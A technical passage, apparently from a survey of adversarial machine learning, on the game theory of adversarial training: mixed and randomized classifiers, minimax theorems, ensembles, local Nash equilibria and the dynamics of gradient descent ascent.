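The ReLU detector with a malicious input had no equilibrium until the evader could choose between −1 and 1 at random. Randomization works in many other games too. If a game has no equilibrium, we can let each player choose a probability distribution over its original strategies. This larger game has the convex structure that the original lacks.

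Suppose the learner draws its parameters $\theta$ from a distribution $\mu$, and the evader independently draws its alterations $\delta$ from a distribution $\nu$. The expected payoff is

$$F(\mu,\nu)=\int\!\!\int f(\theta,\delta)\,d\mu(\theta)\,d\nu(\delta).$$

If the learner tosses a coin to decide between $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$, its expected loss is the average of $F(\mu_1,\nu)$ and $F(\mu_2,\nu)$. The payoff is therefore linear in $\mu$ and, for the same reason, in $\nu$, however irregular the network is. Mixing two networks means using each some of the time, without averaging their weights. In the two-weight network, a coin toss between $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$ fits the data perfectly, although their midpoint does not.

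### Glicksberg's theorem

Nash's theorem covers only games with finitely many pure strategies. Glicksberg (1952), in *A Further Generalization of the Kakutani Fixed Point Theorem*, extended it to infinite strategy sets. If both players' strategy sets are compact and the payoffs are continuous, the game has a Nash equilibrium in mixed strategies.

One way to prove this is to restrict each player to a finite grid of strategies, take a Nash equilibrium of that finite game, and then refine the grid. By compactness, some sequence of these equilibria converges to a pair of distributions, and by continuity, neither player can gain by deviating from that pair.

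Many games with neural networks meet these conditions. The output of a ReLU network varies continuously with its weights and its input, and cross-entropy varies continuously with that output. If the weights are restricted to a closed ball and the perturbation set is closed and bounded, adversarial training on a finite sample has a mixed equilibrium. The equilibrium need not be unique, but in a zero-sum game every equilibrium gives the same expected loss.

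However, the theorem does not show how to find the equilibrium, and the learner's distribution may involve infinitely many networks. The theorem also does not cover the classification error, which jumps from 0 to 1 at the decision boundary. A game with a discontinuous loss may have no equilibrium. Sion and Wolfe (1957), in *On a Game Without a Value*, constructed a zero-sum game in which each player picks a number between 0 and 1. Even with mixed strategies, the minimizing player cannot guarantee a loss below 3/7, and the maximizing player cannot guarantee more than 1/3.

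### When attacks cost something

Pinot and colleagues study a game in which the learner may use the sign of any continuous function as its classifier, and the evader may move each input by at most $\varepsilon$. If the evader faces no penalty for moving inputs, a pure equilibrium can exist. In their example, the two classes follow bell curves on a line, and the classifier's boundary lies midway between them. The evader moves every input as far as it can towards the boundary, including inputs that cannot reach it. Both curves shift towards the middle, so the best boundary stays where it was. Pinot and colleagues regard this equilibrium as pathological because many of the evader's moves don't change how an input is classified.

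They then penalize the evader, either for the share of inputs it moves or for the average distance it moves them. The penalty is small enough that causing an error is always worthwhile, but needless moves now lower the evader's payoff. Any classifier that uses both labels has a strip of inputs within $\varepsilon$ of its boundary that it labels positive. The evader moves every positive input in this strip to the boundary or across it, but does not move the negative inputs, which the classifier already gets wrong. The strip now contains only negative inputs, so the learner's best response is to label it negative. Therefore, no classifier that uses both labels is a best response to the evader's best attack against it.

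The two kinds of evader cause the same errors against any fixed classifier and differ only in their needless moves. In the free game, those moves keep the learner's boundary in place. The existence of a pure equilibrium can therefore depend on needless moves, even though they do not affect the robust error of any classifier.

### A zero duality gap for the classification error

Meunier and colleagues let both players randomize and charge nothing for attacks. The evader chooses a new data distribution $Q$ from the set $\mathcal A_\varepsilon$ of distributions that it can produce by moving each input by at most $\varepsilon$ and keeping its label. It may send the same input to different places at random. Their assumptions are weaker than Glicksberg's:

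- The loss lies between 0 and some bound $M$.
- For fixed parameters, the loss is upper semicontinuous in the input. Where it jumps, it takes the higher value at the jump itself.
- Closed balls in the input space are compact, as they are for ordinary vectors.

The classification error satisfies these conditions if a score exactly on the boundary counts as an error. The learner's parameters may be unbounded. Under these assumptions, the order of moves makes no difference:

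$$\inf_{\mu}\max_{Q\in\mathcal A_\varepsilon}\mathbb E_{\theta\sim\mu,(x,y)\sim Q}\,L(\theta,x,y)=\max_{Q\in\mathcal A_\varepsilon}\inf_{\mu}\mathbb E_{\theta\sim\mu,(x,y)\sim Q}\,L(\theta,x,y).$$

The proof first shows that $\mathcal A_\varepsilon$ is convex and compact. Since the payoff is linear in each player's distribution, a minimax theorem by Fan then applies. This theorem requires compactness and semicontinuity for only one player.

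The evader always has an optimal distribution $Q^*$, but the learner may only have a sequence of ever better mixtures with no best one. For any $\eta>0$, some mixture has a robust loss within $\eta$ of the optimum, and together with $Q^*$ it forms an approximate equilibrium. The equilibrium is exact if some mixture attains the infimum. Meunier and colleagues show that this happens when the parameter set is compact and the loss is lower semicontinuous in the parameters, meaning that it takes the lower value at a jump. Cross-entropy meets this condition if weights and inputs are bounded, but the classification error generally does not, because it takes the higher value when a score is on the decision boundary. For the classification error, their theorem guarantees only approximate equilibria unless the learner chooses from a finite list of networks.

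An evader that knows the learner's mixture of classifiers gains nothing by randomizing, because some best response sends each input to a single point. It needs randomness only to stop the learner from adapting to its attack. In *Adversarial Distributional Training for Robust Deep Learning*, Dong, Deng and colleagues (2020) train one network against an evader who chooses distributions. They point out that the evader's best distribution collapses to a single point, reducing their method to ordinary adversarial training. To prevent this, they reward the evader for spreading its attacks out. The reward exposes the network to more varied attacks, but it also changes the evader's payoff and therefore the game.

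### Choosing from a limited set of distributions

A distribution over all possible networks is hard to represent. *Randomized Prediction Games for Adversarial Machine Learning* (Rota Bulò, Biggio and colleagues, 2016) therefore lets each player choose only the parameters of a distribution of fixed form. It builds on the game of Brückner and colleagues.

The game of Rota Bulò and colleagues has an equilibrium if the expected costs are continuous and each is quasi-convex in that player's own parameters. A function is quasi-convex if the points where it stays below any given level form a convex set. This condition is restrictive because the expected cost is linear in the distribution but not in its parameters. For example, if the evader can choose only the mean of a narrow bell curve, the midpoint between a curve at −1 and a curve at 1 is a curve at 0, whereas equilibrium in the ReLU detector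 game requires half the probability at each end. Rota Bulò and colleagues again use Rosen's monotonicity condition for uniqueness. They report a better trade-off between detection and false alarms than earlier secure classifiers on handwritten digits, spam and malicious PDF files, even against attacks that their classifier was not designed for.

Rathbun, Mahmood and colleagues (2022), in *Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning*, make the game finite instead. Their framework, GaME, starts from a list of existing defences and a list of attacks. They measure the accuracy $r_{d,a}$ of each defence $d$ against each attack $a$ and solve a linear program for the learner's probabilities $p_d$:

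$$\max_{p,\,r}\ r\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_d p_d\,r_{d,a}\ge r\ \text{ for every attack } a.$$

The solution is an exact equilibrium of the table. On CIFAR10, the mixture had 63% accuracy under the strongest attack in the study, compared with 45% for the best single defence, and 96.2% accuracy on clean images. On Tiny ImageNet, a harder set of small photographs, the mixture had 24.5% accuracy under attack and the best single defence had 11%. Allowing the learner to reject suspicious inputs raised accuracy under attack to 82.31% on CIFAR10 and 57.40% on Tiny ImageNet, but lowered clean accuracy to 82.9% and 67.3%, respectively.

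These figures hold only for the listed attacks, and adding a column for a new attack may lower the value. The evader in the table must also use one attack method for all images. Under the robust loss, the evader chooses the worst alteration for each image separately, which can only increase the learner's loss.

### Training a mixture of networks

With $L$ fixed networks, the learner only has to choose their probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_L$. The robust loss is a maximum of linear functions of these probabilities, so it is convex and an exact equilibrium exists. Meunier and colleagues find the probabilities as follows:

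1. Compute the evader's best response to the current mixture.
2. Measure each network's loss on the attacked data.
3. Reduce each network's probability in proportion to its loss, and then return to the nearest valid set of probabilities.

If the losses in step 2 are accurate to within $\eta$, the best mixture found in $T$ rounds has a robust loss within $2\eta+2M\sqrt{L/T}$ of the optimum. With four networks ($L=4$) and $M=1$, the second term takes 160,000 rounds to fall to 0.01. Step 1 is also NP-hard in general, so an efficient exact algorithm is unlikely to exist. It is NP-hard even for linear classifiers, because finding an alteration that fools the most classifiers is equivalent to finding a linear rule with the fewest errors.

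In their CIFAR10 experiments, Meunier and colleagues also train the networks themselves. They attack the current mixture, update one of the networks on the attacked images, and periodically adjust the probabilities. They test one to four ResNet18 networks against changes of at most 8/255 per pixel. The mixtures beat ordinary adversarial training by more than one percentage point, with no loss of clean accuracy. Training took about four times as long with two networks, eight times with three and twelve times with four. Meunier and colleagues kept the better of two runs for each setting and caution that the amount of computation required makes precise conclusions difficult.

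The benefit of mixing depends on how hard it is to fool all the networks at once. For any mixture, the robust loss equals

$$\sum_k p_k\,\rho(\theta_k)-G,$$

$$G=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\Big[\sum_k p_k\max_{\delta\in S}L(\theta_k,x_i+\delta,y_i)-\max_{\delta\in S}\sum_k p_kL(\theta_k,x_i+\delta,y_i)\Big].$$

The gap $G$ is how much the evader loses by having to use the same alteration against every network. A mixture beats its best member only if $G$ exceeds the members' average robust loss minus the best member's robust loss. *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues, 2023) uses this gap to describe when a mixture outperforms every classifier in the original class.

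If networks have similar weaknesses, one alteration may fool them all, making $G$ small. $G$ may be larger when the defences are very different. In the experiments of Rathbun and colleagues, attacks designed for one defence fooled another only 21.62% of the time on average. $G$ could still be small, because an attack designed against several defences together may do much better.

### Can a deterministic classifier do as well?

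Randomization may be unnecessary if the learner can choose from a richer set of classifiers. *On the robustness of randomized classifiers to adversarial examples* (2021) defines a randomized classifier as a map from each input to a probability distribution over labels. With two classes, this is a function $h(x)$ that gives the probability of labelling $x$ positive. We can turn it into a deterministic classifier $h_\alpha$ by labelling $x$ positive when $h(x)>\alpha$, for some threshold $\alpha$ between 0 and 1.

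Consider a negative input, and let $H$ be the highest value of $h$ within the evader's reach. The evader fools the randomized classifier with probability $H$. It fools $h_\alpha$ exactly when $\alpha<H$, which is true for a fraction $H$ of the thresholds. The same argument works for positive inputs. Writing $\rho$ for the robust classification error, we get

$$\rho(h)=\int_0^1\rho(h_\alpha)\,d\alpha.$$

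An average cannot be smaller than all its terms, so some threshold does at least as well as the randomized classifier. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues prove this for binary classification.

In the earlier example of Meunier and colleagues, with points at −1, 0 and 1, a fair coin toss between their two classifiers has a robust error of 3/4. If $\alpha<1/2$, the threshold classifier labels everything outside the middle interval as positive, and the evader can make it fail on every input. If $\alpha\ge1/2$, it labels everything negative and fails on only half the inputs, so this constant classifier beats the coin toss. No classifier can do better, because the evader can move all the positive points to 0, where they are indistinguishable from the negative ones. This attack and the constant classifier form an equilibrium without any randomization.

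Pydi and Jog (2021), in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk*, prove more generally that for two classes and the classification error, the game has a pure equilibrium if the learner may use any measurable classifier, which includes practically any rule one could write down. The evader's pure strategy in their game is a distribution of altered inputs, so it may still send the same input to several places. Meunier and colleagues show that when the classes are more than $2\varepsilon$ apart, labelling each input by the nearer class gives zero robust error.

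Even with these results, randomization can still be necessary in a smaller class. When $h$ comes from a mixture of networks, $h_\alpha$ is a vote that labels an input positive if networks with a total probability above $\alpha$ do so. A single network of the original size may not be able to compute this vote. In the two-feature game, for instance, the vote would check both features, which the learner cannot do. The game can therefore be enlarged by allowing either randomization or bigger classifiers. A vote requires running every network on each input, while a mixture requires running only one.

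*Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty* (2021) studies a game whose optimal defences randomize over simple threshold classifiers. The learner would therefore lose nothing in that game by using only these classifiers, even though they form a small class. Its VC dimension is 1, which means that it can produce at most three of the four possible labellings of any two inputs.

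#### Attack costs and more than two classes

The threshold argument fails if the evader incurs a penalty for attacking. Suppose an error is worth 1 to the evader, the penalty is 0.6, and the best alteration of an input fools a mixture half the time. The evader's expected gain of 0.5 is less than the penalty, so it leaves the input alone. Half of the threshold classifiers always fail on that alteration, and attacking one of them would give the evader a net gain of 0.4. Randomization can therefore deter attacks that would be worthwhile against a deterministic classifier. This reconciles the result of Gnecco Heredia and colleagues with that of Pinot and colleagues, who prove that a mixture can outperform any deterministic classifier in their game with penalized attacks.

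Samsinger, Merkle and colleagues (2021), in *When Should You Defend Your Classifier?*, also let the evader choose not to attack. They find that when each player has two options, equilibria can be pure or mixed, depending on the costs and accuracies. They also calculate, using Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR10 results, that an undefended network classifies more inputs correctly than an adversarially trained one when fewer than about 17% of inputs are attacks.

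The argument also requires two classes. With three, randomization can help even when the learner may use any deterministic classifier. For example, suppose three inputs with different labels lie at the corners of an equilateral triangle with sides of length $2\varepsilon$. The evader can move any two of them to their common midpoint, but it cannot bring all three together. A deterministic classifier must choose one label at each midpoint, so at most one input is safe and the robust error is at least 2/3. A classifier that chooses between the two labels at each midpoint with equal probability has a robust error of 1/2. *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification* (Gnecco-Heredia, Sammut and colleagues, 2025) analyses such conflicts with graph theory and constructs further distributions where randomization reduces the best achievable error.

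### How many networks a mixture needs

Even if the optimal mixture contains infinitely many networks, a finite sample from it can come close. Suppose the evader has $N$ possible altered inputs in total, counting every permitted alteration of every example. Draw $k$ networks independently from the optimal mixture and give them equal probability. By Hoeffding's inequality, the average loss on any one altered input exceeds its expected value by more than $\eta$ with probability at most $e^{-2k\eta^2/M^2}$. Adding up these probabilities shows that some choice of $k$ networks is within $\eta$ of optimal everywhere if

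$$k>\frac{M^2\ln N}{2\eta^2}.$$

Even with the logarithm, this number is large. A CIFAR10 image has 3,072 colour components, and a perturbation limit of 8/255 allows each to take up to 17 values. With 50,000 training images, $\ln N$ is about 8,700. About 1.7 million networks are then enough to guarantee a classification error within 0.05 of the optimum. This is an upper bound, so a handful may be enough in practice, but the theory does not guarantee that.

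*Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets* (Arora, Ge and colleagues, 2017) uses a similar sampling argument for games in which one network generates data and another tries to distinguish it from real data. The number of networks in the approximate equilibrium grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters in each network and to $1/\eta^2$. Gidel and colleagues combine the sampled networks into one larger network, so a closer approximation requires a wider network.

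A similar count applies to removing the randomness altogether. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) fixes several random draws in advance and classifies by majority vote among them. The number of draws needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of options open to the evader. If every permitted alteration of an input fools the randomized classifier clearly less than half the time, the vote will be right with high probability. If some alteration fools it more than half the time, the vote will probably be wrong. The fraction of such inputs is at most twice the randomized classifier's robust error, so removing the randomness may up to double that error.

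### Repeated queries and weak attacks

A mixed equilibrium limits the evader's average success rate, but sometimes the evader needs only one success. If an altered program escapes detection half the time and the learner randomizes independently for each submission, at least one of five attempts succeeds with probability 31/32. Storing the answer for each program doesn't solve this problem, because a trivial change creates a new program. *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples* (2018) models an evader who submits samples to the classifier through an oracle. It counts near-copies of a successful image only once, because changing a few pixels usually gives another successful image. To limit repeated attempts, a randomized detector may have to restrict the number of submissions. Voting over many random draws makes the answer more stable, but Samsinger and colleagues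 note that classifying each sample many times can raise running costs by orders of magnitude.

Randomized classifiers are also harder to test. *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization* (2017) applies random transformations to images before classifying them. In one test, the evader largely ignores the randomness and computes its attack using a single fixed transformation. Iterative attacks of this kind often fooled the classifier with that transformation but had almost no effect on the randomized version. Rathbun and colleagues instead average the gradient over many random transformations. Their attack reduced one randomized defence's accuracy from 95.3% to 15%, while attacks without this averaging left it at about 40% or higher.

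Averaging can also mislead when the mixture contains only a few networks. Meunier and colleagues choose attacks to maximize the mixture's expected loss, but this can miss the best attack when the loss is a surrogate for classification error. Suppose two networks give the correct class the scores $1-u$ and $1-v$, and each errs when its score is zero or less. The evader chooses $u$ and $v$ with $u^2+v^2\le1.2^2$. Setting $u=1.2$ and $v=0$ fools one network, so an equal mixture errs half the time. But the average logistic loss is highest at $u=v\approx0.85$, where both scores are still positive. Even an attack that maximizes the average loss exactly would therefore fool neither network, and the measured accuracy on this input would be perfect.

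Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, designed an attack to avoid this problem. They found that randomized ensembles were more vulnerable than single adversarially trained networks, even though the ensembles did better under the usual adapted PGD attack. This casts doubt on the gain Pinot and colleagues reported for their mixture, which had 55% accuracy on CIFAR10 under an adapted PGD attack, compared with 42% for adversarial training.

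The choice of attack can change which mixture looks most accurate. With five networks, Meunier and colleagues measured the highest accuracy under 20-step PGD at epoch 198, near the end of training. Under a stronger attack with 100 steps, the mixture from epoch 198 had 45.3% accuracy, while the one from epoch 101 had 47.6%.

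## Local Nash equilibria

The mixtures in the previous section may need far more networks than a learner can train. A learner who wants to deploy one network needs a solution in pure strategies, and one way to get it is to weaken the definition of equilibrium. In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing only their own choice, by any amount. A local Nash equilibrium requires this only for small changes, which are the only ones a gradient method tests.

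Ratliff, Burden and Sastry (2014), in *On the Characterization of Local Nash Equilibria in Continuous Games*, give two reasons for studying local Nash equilibria. First, players with limited reasoning ability may look only for locally optimal choices. Second, confirming a global equilibrium requires checking a non-convex inequality over a whole set of strategies, which they regard as generally intractable, whereas the local tests need only the costs and their derivatives at a single point.

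### Definition and tests

In the zero-sum game, $(\theta^*,\delta^*)$ is a local Nash equilibrium if there is a radius $r>0$ such that

$$f(\theta^*,\delta)\le f(\theta^*,\delta^*)\le f(\theta,\delta^*)$$

for every permitted $\theta$ within $r$ of $\theta^*$ and every permitted $\delta$ within $r$ of $\delta^*$. Every Nash equilibrium is also a local one.

If $f$ is smooth and neither player is at the edge of its strategy set, derivatives give three tests:

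- **First-order condition.** Both gradients vanish: $\nabla_\theta f=0$ and $\nabla_\delta f=0$. Points that satisfy this are called stationary.
- **Second-order necessary condition.** The payoff does not curve downwards in any direction open to the learner, or upwards in any direction open to the evader: $\nabla^2_{\theta\theta}f\succeq0$ and $\nabla^2_{\delta\delta}f\preceq0$.
- **Second-order sufficient condition.** A stationary point is a local Nash equilibrium if both curvatures are strict: $\nabla^2_{\theta\theta}f\succ0$ and $\nabla^2_{\delta\delta}f\prec0$.

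A point that passes the necessary test but fails the sufficient one may or may not be a local Nash equilibrium. For example, suppose the learner picks a number $x$ and the evader picks a number $y$. The functions $x^4-y^4$ and $y^4-x^4$ both have zero second derivatives at the origin, but the origin is a local Nash equilibrium only for $x^4-y^4$.

The definition of a local Nash equilibrium varies one player's choice while holding the other's fixed, so none of the tests uses the mixed derivatives $\nabla^2_{\theta\delta}f$, which measure how a change by one player alters the slope that the other faces.

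### Differential Nash equilibria

Ratliff and colleagues extend the sufficient test to general-sum games with any number of players. With the learner's cost $C_L$ and the evader's cost $C_E$, a differential Nash equilibrium is a point where

$$\nabla_\theta C_L=0,\quad \nabla_\delta C_E=0,\quad \nabla^2_{\theta\theta}C_L\succ0,\quad \nabla^2_{\delta\delta}C_E\succ0.$$

Every such point is provably a strict local Nash equilibrium, meaning that any small change by one player alone raises that player's cost.

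When a single player minimizes a function, strict curvature also guarantees that no other minimum lies nearby. In a game it does not. In an example of Ratliff and colleagues, Betty and Sue heat adjoining rooms at settings $u_1$ and $u_2$, with costs $\frac12u_1^2-u_1u_2$ and $\frac12u_2^2-u_1u_2$. Each player's best response is to match the other, so every point with $u_1=u_2$ is a differential Nash equilibrium. To exclude such lines of equilibria, Ratliff and colleagues require the pseudo-Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the players' gradients, to be invertible. Here that matrix is

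$$\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix},$$

which has determinant zero. If Betty's cost is $\frac12u_1^2-au_1u_2$ instead, with any $a\ne1$, only $(0,0)$ remains.

Equilibria that pass this extra test are called non-degenerate. They are isolated, and after a small smooth change to the costs, an equilibrium of the same kind still exists nearby. The second property matters for a learner who has only estimated the evader's costs. In zero-sum games, every differential Nash equilibrium passes the test because the symmetric part of the matrix is positive definite there.

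According to *On Gradient-Based Learning in Continuous Games* (2018), the games with a local Nash equilibrium that is not isolated and strict form a set of measure zero. Zero-sum games also form a set of measure zero, so this result does not show what is typical among them. *Local Nash Equilibria are Isolated, Strict Local Nash Equilibria in 'Almost All' Zero-Sum Continuous Games* (2020) proves a separate theorem for the zero-sum case.

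Neural networks can easily be exceptions, because their payoffs are not arbitrary smooth functions. Doubling the weights into a ReLU unit and halving the weights out of it leaves the output unchanged, so good weights lie on continuous curves of constant loss. In the two-weight network with loss $(w_1w_2-1)^2$, every point with $w_1w_2=1$ is a minimum, and the Hessian at $(1,1)$ has eigenvalues 4 and 0. The sufficient test therefore fails there, even though the loss is zero. If we add the penalty $\frac\lambda2(w_1^2+w_2^2)$ with $0<\lambda<2$, only two minima remain, and the test succeeds at both because the eigenvalues are $2\lambda$ and $4-2\lambda$, which are positive.

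### A smooth game with no local equilibrium

Weakening the definition does not guarantee that an equilibrium exists. Jin and colleagues show this with the payoff $f(x,y)=\sin(x+y)$, where the learner chooses any real $x$ to minimize $f$ and the evader chooses any real $y$ to maximize it. Both partial derivatives equal $\cos(x+y)$, so the stationary points are those where $x+y=(k+\frac12)\pi$ for an integer $k$. Both second derivatives equal $-\sin(x+y)$. For even $k$ they are −1, so the learner is at a maximum of its own loss and would gain by moving either way. For odd $k$ they are 1, so the evader is at a minimum of its payoff and would gain by moving. A local Nash equilibrium must be a stationary point, so none exists.

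The game therefore has no pure Nash equilibrium, local or global. Both players control $x+y$ and want opposite things from it. The game does have a mixed Nash equilibrium in which each player draws its number uniformly between 0 and $2\pi$, since either player's draw makes the expected payoff 0 whatever the other player does.

### Local Nash equilibria and gradient descent ascent

The main argument for the notion is that GDA is attracted to these points. Near a stationary point $z^*=(\theta^*,\delta^*)$, one GDA step of size $\alpha$ changes $z$ by approximately $-\alpha J(z-z^*)$, where

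$$J=\begin{pmatrix}P&B\\-B^\top&Q\end{pmatrix},\qquad P=\nabla^2_{\theta\theta}f,\quad Q=-\nabla^2_{\delta\delta}f,\quad B=\nabla^2_{\theta\delta}f.$$

For any vector $q=(a,b)$ the terms with $B$ cancel, leaving

$$q^\top Jq=a^\top Pa+b^\top Qb.$$

At a differential Nash equilibrium, this quantity is positive for every non-zero $q$, so all eigenvalues of $J$ have positive real parts. With small enough steps, GDA then converges to the equilibrium from any nearby starting point. Daskalakis and Panageas (2018), in *The Limit Points of (Optimistic) Gradient Descent in Min-Max Optimization*, add that GDA with small steps avoids unstable stationary points from almost every starting point.

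Without strict curvature, GDA can move away from a Nash equilibrium. For $f=xy$, the origin is a Nash equilibrium, but the second derivatives with respect to $x$ and $y$ are both zero there, and each GDA step multiplies $x^2+y^2$ by $1+\alpha^2$. With $\alpha=0.1$, the distance from the equilibrium doubles about every 140 steps.

The argument also depends on the game being zero-sum. If Betty's coupling is $a=4$, the origin is a non-degenerate differential Nash equilibrium, but the matrix of derivatives has eigenvalues 3 and −1, so two players who each follow their own gradient will almost always drift away from the origin.

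Even in zero-sum games the converse fails, and this is the main argument against the notion. Since $J$ can have positive eigenvalues without being positive definite, GDA can settle at points that fail the Nash test. Daskalakis and Panageas give the example

$$f(x,y)=-\tfrac18x^2-\tfrac12y^2+\tfrac35xy.$$

At the origin $J$ has eigenvalues 0.2 and 0.55, so GDA converges there. But with $y$ held at 0, the learner's loss is $-\frac18x^2$, so any move away from the origin would lower it. GDA stays at the origin because the evader also moves. When the learner shifts to $x$, the evader's best response is $y=0.6x$, and the payoff becomes $0.055x^2$, which is worse for the learner than staying at the origin.

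Daskalakis and Panageas also built a polynomial with several kinds of stationary point and ran both GDA and an optimistic variant from 10,000 random starts. The variant doubles the current gradient step and subtracts the previous one, which prevents the divergence seen with $xy$. GDA reached a local Nash equilibrium in 78% of runs and a stable point of another kind in 19%. The optimistic variant reached a local Nash equilibrium in 35% of runs and other points in 55%. The remaining runs did not converge. These percentages depend on the chosen polynomial, but in this example the optimistic variant was clearly more likely than GDA to converge to points that are not local Nash equilibria.

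The same thing seems to happen in real training. Generative adversarial networks (GANs) pit a network that generates artificial data against one that tries to detect it. In *A Closer Look at the Optimization Landscapes of Generative Adversarial Networks*, Berard, Gidel and colleagues (2019) trained GANs on synthetic data, MNIST and CIFAR10 and examined the points where training settled. The generator was at a saddle point of its own loss, so a small change to the generator alone could have lowered that loss, yet the networks performed very well. Berard and colleagues conclude that reaching a local Nash equilibrium may matter less than expected.

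### Methods that reach only local Nash equilibria

Other researchers treat the additional stable points as a defect of GDA and change the algorithm. Adolphs, Daneshmand and colleagues (2018), in *Local Saddle Point Optimization*, add a step that exploits curvature, in a method they call CESP. At each iteration they compute the smallest eigenvalue $\lambda$ of $\nabla^2_{\theta\theta}f$ and its eigenvector $u$. If $\lambda$ is negative, the learner has a direction of downward curvature, and CESP adds to its usual gradient step the vector

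$$\frac{\lambda}{2\kappa}\,\mathrm{sgn}(u^\top\nabla_\theta f)\,u,$$

where $\kappa$ bounds how fast the Hessian can change. The evader gets a matching step along its direction of greatest upward curvature. At a point that GDA would accept but that fails the Nash test, this extra step is not zero, so the method moves on. If every local Nash equilibrium has strict curvature, these equilibria are exactly the points where CESP can stop. Adolphs and colleagues do not prove that it stops anywhere.

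Adolphs and colleagues tested CESP on a problem close to a prediction game. The learner was a small sigmoid network classifying 569 breast-cancer samples, and the adversary chose how much weight each sample received instead of altering the samples. When CESP converged, the learner's curvature was positive in every direction, which plain gradient steps did not reliably achieve. In a GAN trained on MNIST, however, some Hessian eigenvalues were zero at the end of training, which violates the assumptions of their analysis.

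Mazumdar, Jordan and Sastry (2019), in *On Finding Local Nash Equilibria (and Only Local Nash Equilibria)*, instead remove the interaction that holds GDA at the wrong points. Let $\omega$ be the stacked gradient $(\nabla_\theta f,-\nabla_\delta f)$, whose matrix of derivatives is $J$. In its simplest form, their method follows

$$\frac{dz}{dt}=-\tfrac12\left(\omega+J^\top J^{-1}\omega\right).$$

Close to a stationary point, the added term behaves like $J^\top(z-z^*)$, so averaging it with the original gradient term leaves the symmetric part of $J$, which contains $P$ and $Q$ but not $B$. This symmetric matrix has real eigenvalues, which are all positive if and only if the point is a differential Nash equilibrium. The method, local symplectic surgery, is therefore attracted only to these equilibria and does not spiral around them. To avoid inverting $J$, Mazumdar and colleagues approximate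 the correction with an auxiliary variable, which they update with its own, faster gradient steps.

GDA is attracted to four points on a test function, three of which are local Nash equilibria. The corrected dynamics converged only to those three. But Mazumdar and colleagues acknowledge that their method may still cycle elsewhere and may diverge if the game has no local Nash equilibrium.

Gupta, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Second-Order Algorithms for Finding Local Nash Equilibria in Zero-Sum Games*, point out that neither method comes with a rate of convergence. With their own method, the error near an equilibrium shrinks by at least a constant factor per step. They assume that each player's own Hessian is invertible at every stationary point, an assumption that the unpenalized two-weight network violates.

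### How well the notion fits adversarial training

Jin and colleagues object that local Nash equilibria describe simultaneous moves, while adversarial training is sequential. The difference matters in the quadratic example, where the robust loss is $\max_y f(x,y)=0.055x^2$, so $x=0$ is the best choice for a learner who moves first. Local symplectic surgery rejects that point because it removes the effect of the evader's response. On this payoff its equation becomes $dx/dt=x/4$ and $dy/dt=-y$, so $x$ and the robust loss grow without limit. Plain GDA finds the optimum. Local minimax points, covered in the next section, are designed to include optima like this one.

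The restriction to small changes is also odd for the evader. In Mądry and colleagues' training loop, each attack begins at a new random point, so the evader can abandon its previous attack. A local Nash equilibrium protects the learner only against attacks close to the current ones.

ReLU networks cause a further difficulty because the tests require second derivatives, which these networks do not have everywhere. Mazumdar and colleagues used the smooth tanh function in their GAN to meet this requirement. In a ReLU network, the inputs divide into regions on which the scores are linear, and cross-entropy is a convex function of the scores. The loss is therefore convex in the input within each region, so $\nabla^2_{\delta\delta}f$ is never negative definite, and the sufficient test fails at every interior point where it can be applied. A convex function can have an interior local maximum only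 where it is constant nearby. The evader's local maxima must therefore lie on flat stretches, at the kinks between regions, or on the boundary of the perturbation set. In the example of the ReLU detector with a harmless input, the evader moves to a kink at the peak of the score, where the derivative does not exist.

Boundary points are just as important for linear classifiers, where the worst alteration moves every coordinate with a non-zero weight to its limit. The gradient there is not zero, so even the first-order condition fails. The same happens in the $\sin(x+y)$ game if both players must choose numbers between −1/2 and 1/2. The payoff then rises with $x+y$, so the learner picks −1/2 and the evader picks 1/2. This is a global Nash equilibrium, although both derivatives equal 1. *A Low-Rank Symplectic Gradient Adjustment Method for Computing Nash Equilibria* (2025) restricts its convergence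 analysis to interior equilibria for this reason.

Gupta and colleagues give a sufficient test for boundary points in convex strategy sets. It requires

$$(\theta-\theta^*)^\top\nabla_\theta f-(\delta-\delta^*)^\top\nabla_\delta f>0$$

for every other permitted pair nearby, with the gradients taken at $(\theta^*,\delta^*)$. The corner of the restricted sine game passes. Adversarial training usually does not, because the learner's weights are free and its gradient is zero at a solution, so moving the weights alone makes the left side zero. But each player's choice only has to be optimal against the other's, so one can test the players separately. The learner needs a zero gradient and positive definite curvature on the attacked inputs. If the evader may change each coordinate by at most $\varepsilon$, it is enough that

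$$\delta_j=\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_j}$$

for every coordinate $j$ of every input, with no derivative equal to zero.

If the loss is continuously differentiable at such a corner, a small enough change in the weights doesn't change the signs of the derivatives, so the evader's best nearby attack stays the same. The order of moves therefore makes no local difference to the learner. Jin and colleagues' objection still applies where the evader can adjust, for example at a kink in the loss or when some coordinates of the attack lie strictly inside their limits.

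## Equilibria in which the learner moves first

A company that releases a malware detector cannot change it while an evader is studying it. It can release a new version later, but the evader then studies that one too. Jin and colleagues conclude that the definition of a solution should include the order of moves. A learner who moves first should judge each classifier by its robust loss $\rho$. In a Nash equilibrium, the learner instead compares classifiers against a fixed attack, even though the evader would have changed the attack if the classifier had been different.

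The ReLU detector with a malicious input has no pure Nash equilibrium, but the learner does have a best first move. If it puts the peak of the score at $\theta$, the evader moves to the farther end of the interval, at a distance of $1+|\theta|$. The score there is $-|\theta|$, so the robust loss is $\log(1+e^{|\theta|})$, which reaches its minimum of 0.69 at $\theta=0$. Once the evader has moved to 1, the learner would gain by shifting the peak towards 1, but it has already committed. A learner who moved second would put the peak on the input and have a loss of only 0.31, so the duality gap is 0.38.

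### Existence without convexity

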